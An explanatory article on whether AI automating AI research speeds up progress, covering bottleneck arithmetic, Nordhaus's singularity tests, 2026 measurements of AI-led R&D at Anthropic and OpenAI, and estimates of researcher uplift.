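Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI learns to do 90 of them instantly. People still need ten hours for the rest, so the project can't go more than ten times as fast. If AI does 99 of the hours, the limit is 100 times. The work left to people limits the speed-up, but that limit rises as AI takes over more of it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough leads to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

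Uneven automation could also cause a temporary spurt of progress. If two parts of the training process each use half of the computing power, and AI makes only one of them more efficient, total efficiency can at most double. Progress then stalls unless AI starts improving the other part. Some gains are limited from the start, such as when a program already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can at most double in speed.

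Physical limits will eventually push the returns below 1, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. A distant limit would do little to prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that software becomes about 360 times as efficient by the time progress is ten times as fast. A limit of 1,000 times today's efficiency would therefore allow most of that acceleration, while a limit of ten times would prevent it.

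### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, who compiled the price series for computing, looked for signs of a singularity in the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he treats the outcome as depending mainly on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, such as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computers per worker when the price of computers falls 10% relative to wages.

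In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a typical simulation from the paper. The number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, firms replace workers so readily that capital's share of income grows. Economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation does not change. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, the elasticity between tasks is below 1, so scarce human work limits growth.

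Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as a singularity approaches, including accelerating productivity growth and a rise in capital's share of income towards 100%. By Hanson's count, the best estimates went in the wrong direction for four of the six, including productivity growth, which was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises this as not before 2100. Nordhaus published the final version of his paper in 2021, before the rapid spread of language models.

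The productivity test still gives no sign of a singularity, since US output per hour is growing more slowly than it did in 1920–1970. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. In that case, AI research would accelerate while national statistics hardly changed.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

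Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but had not reached level 5 in any area. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's own work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

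In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but their success varied greatly with the type of work. OpenAI reports that they did best at monitoring training runs, with a success rate of 79%, compared with 35% for launching runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

People also still supply most of the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training said people came up with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. One researcher said that one of their ideas began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

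### From automated work to faster progress

Neither the 26% nor the 46% measures how much faster AI is improving. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same speed as before, all the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if some of Claude's work has little value or researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

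The 46% is a success rate for tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. It doesn't show what share of research those tasks make up or how important they are. In September, OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures on agents. As agents take over more work, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and those tasks limit the pace of progress.

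Counting code has similar problems. METR (2026) suggests in a July note that AI may write twice as much code as a person would for the same function. AI may also speed people up more than 20-fold on minor programs that they would otherwise not have written and that are only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Some researchers may produce code with no research value because they enjoy making it with AI.

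A better measure is researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies staff productivity. It still overstates the effect on progress, because research also needs computing power. In its note, METR guesses that overall progress would be twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required uplift at about 5 and cites two other estimates, one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and one from Anthropic.

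The choice makes a large difference. In Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The last column of the table converts this gain into overall progress, assuming that each doubling of productivity multiplies progress by the same factor.

| Source of estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | Overall speed-up at 12-fold uplift |
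|---|---|---|
| METR's note | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 2.9 |
| AI Futures Project | about 8 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | about 40 | 1.6 |

METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power to keep their agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents raise each person's output by about two-thirds. That is far below 12-fold, though the question was hypothetical and concerned a different company's models.

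The most direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that overall progress is 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast.

This is the best available evidence that the loop has begun to speed up progress, but it has important weaknesses. The index covers mainly tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes an Anthropic co-founder explaining that the details might help other companies go faster.

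Epoch AI found that its capability index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI could do little research on its own, so a near-doubling of the pace isn't by itself a sign of feedback. The case for feedback therefore depends on METR's 80% estimate, which METR calls very uncertain.

A speed-up in AI research also doesn't necessarily sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if staff and computing power stay fixed. They calculate that, with returns of about 1, this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift by 2026, which works out to about 9% for each of those points, below the required 15%.

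That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point seems to be growing. The threshold would also fall to about 8% if the returns were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and 9% would then be enough.

AI companies could narrow this uncertainty by publishing how quickly their software becomes more efficient, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A stronger test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
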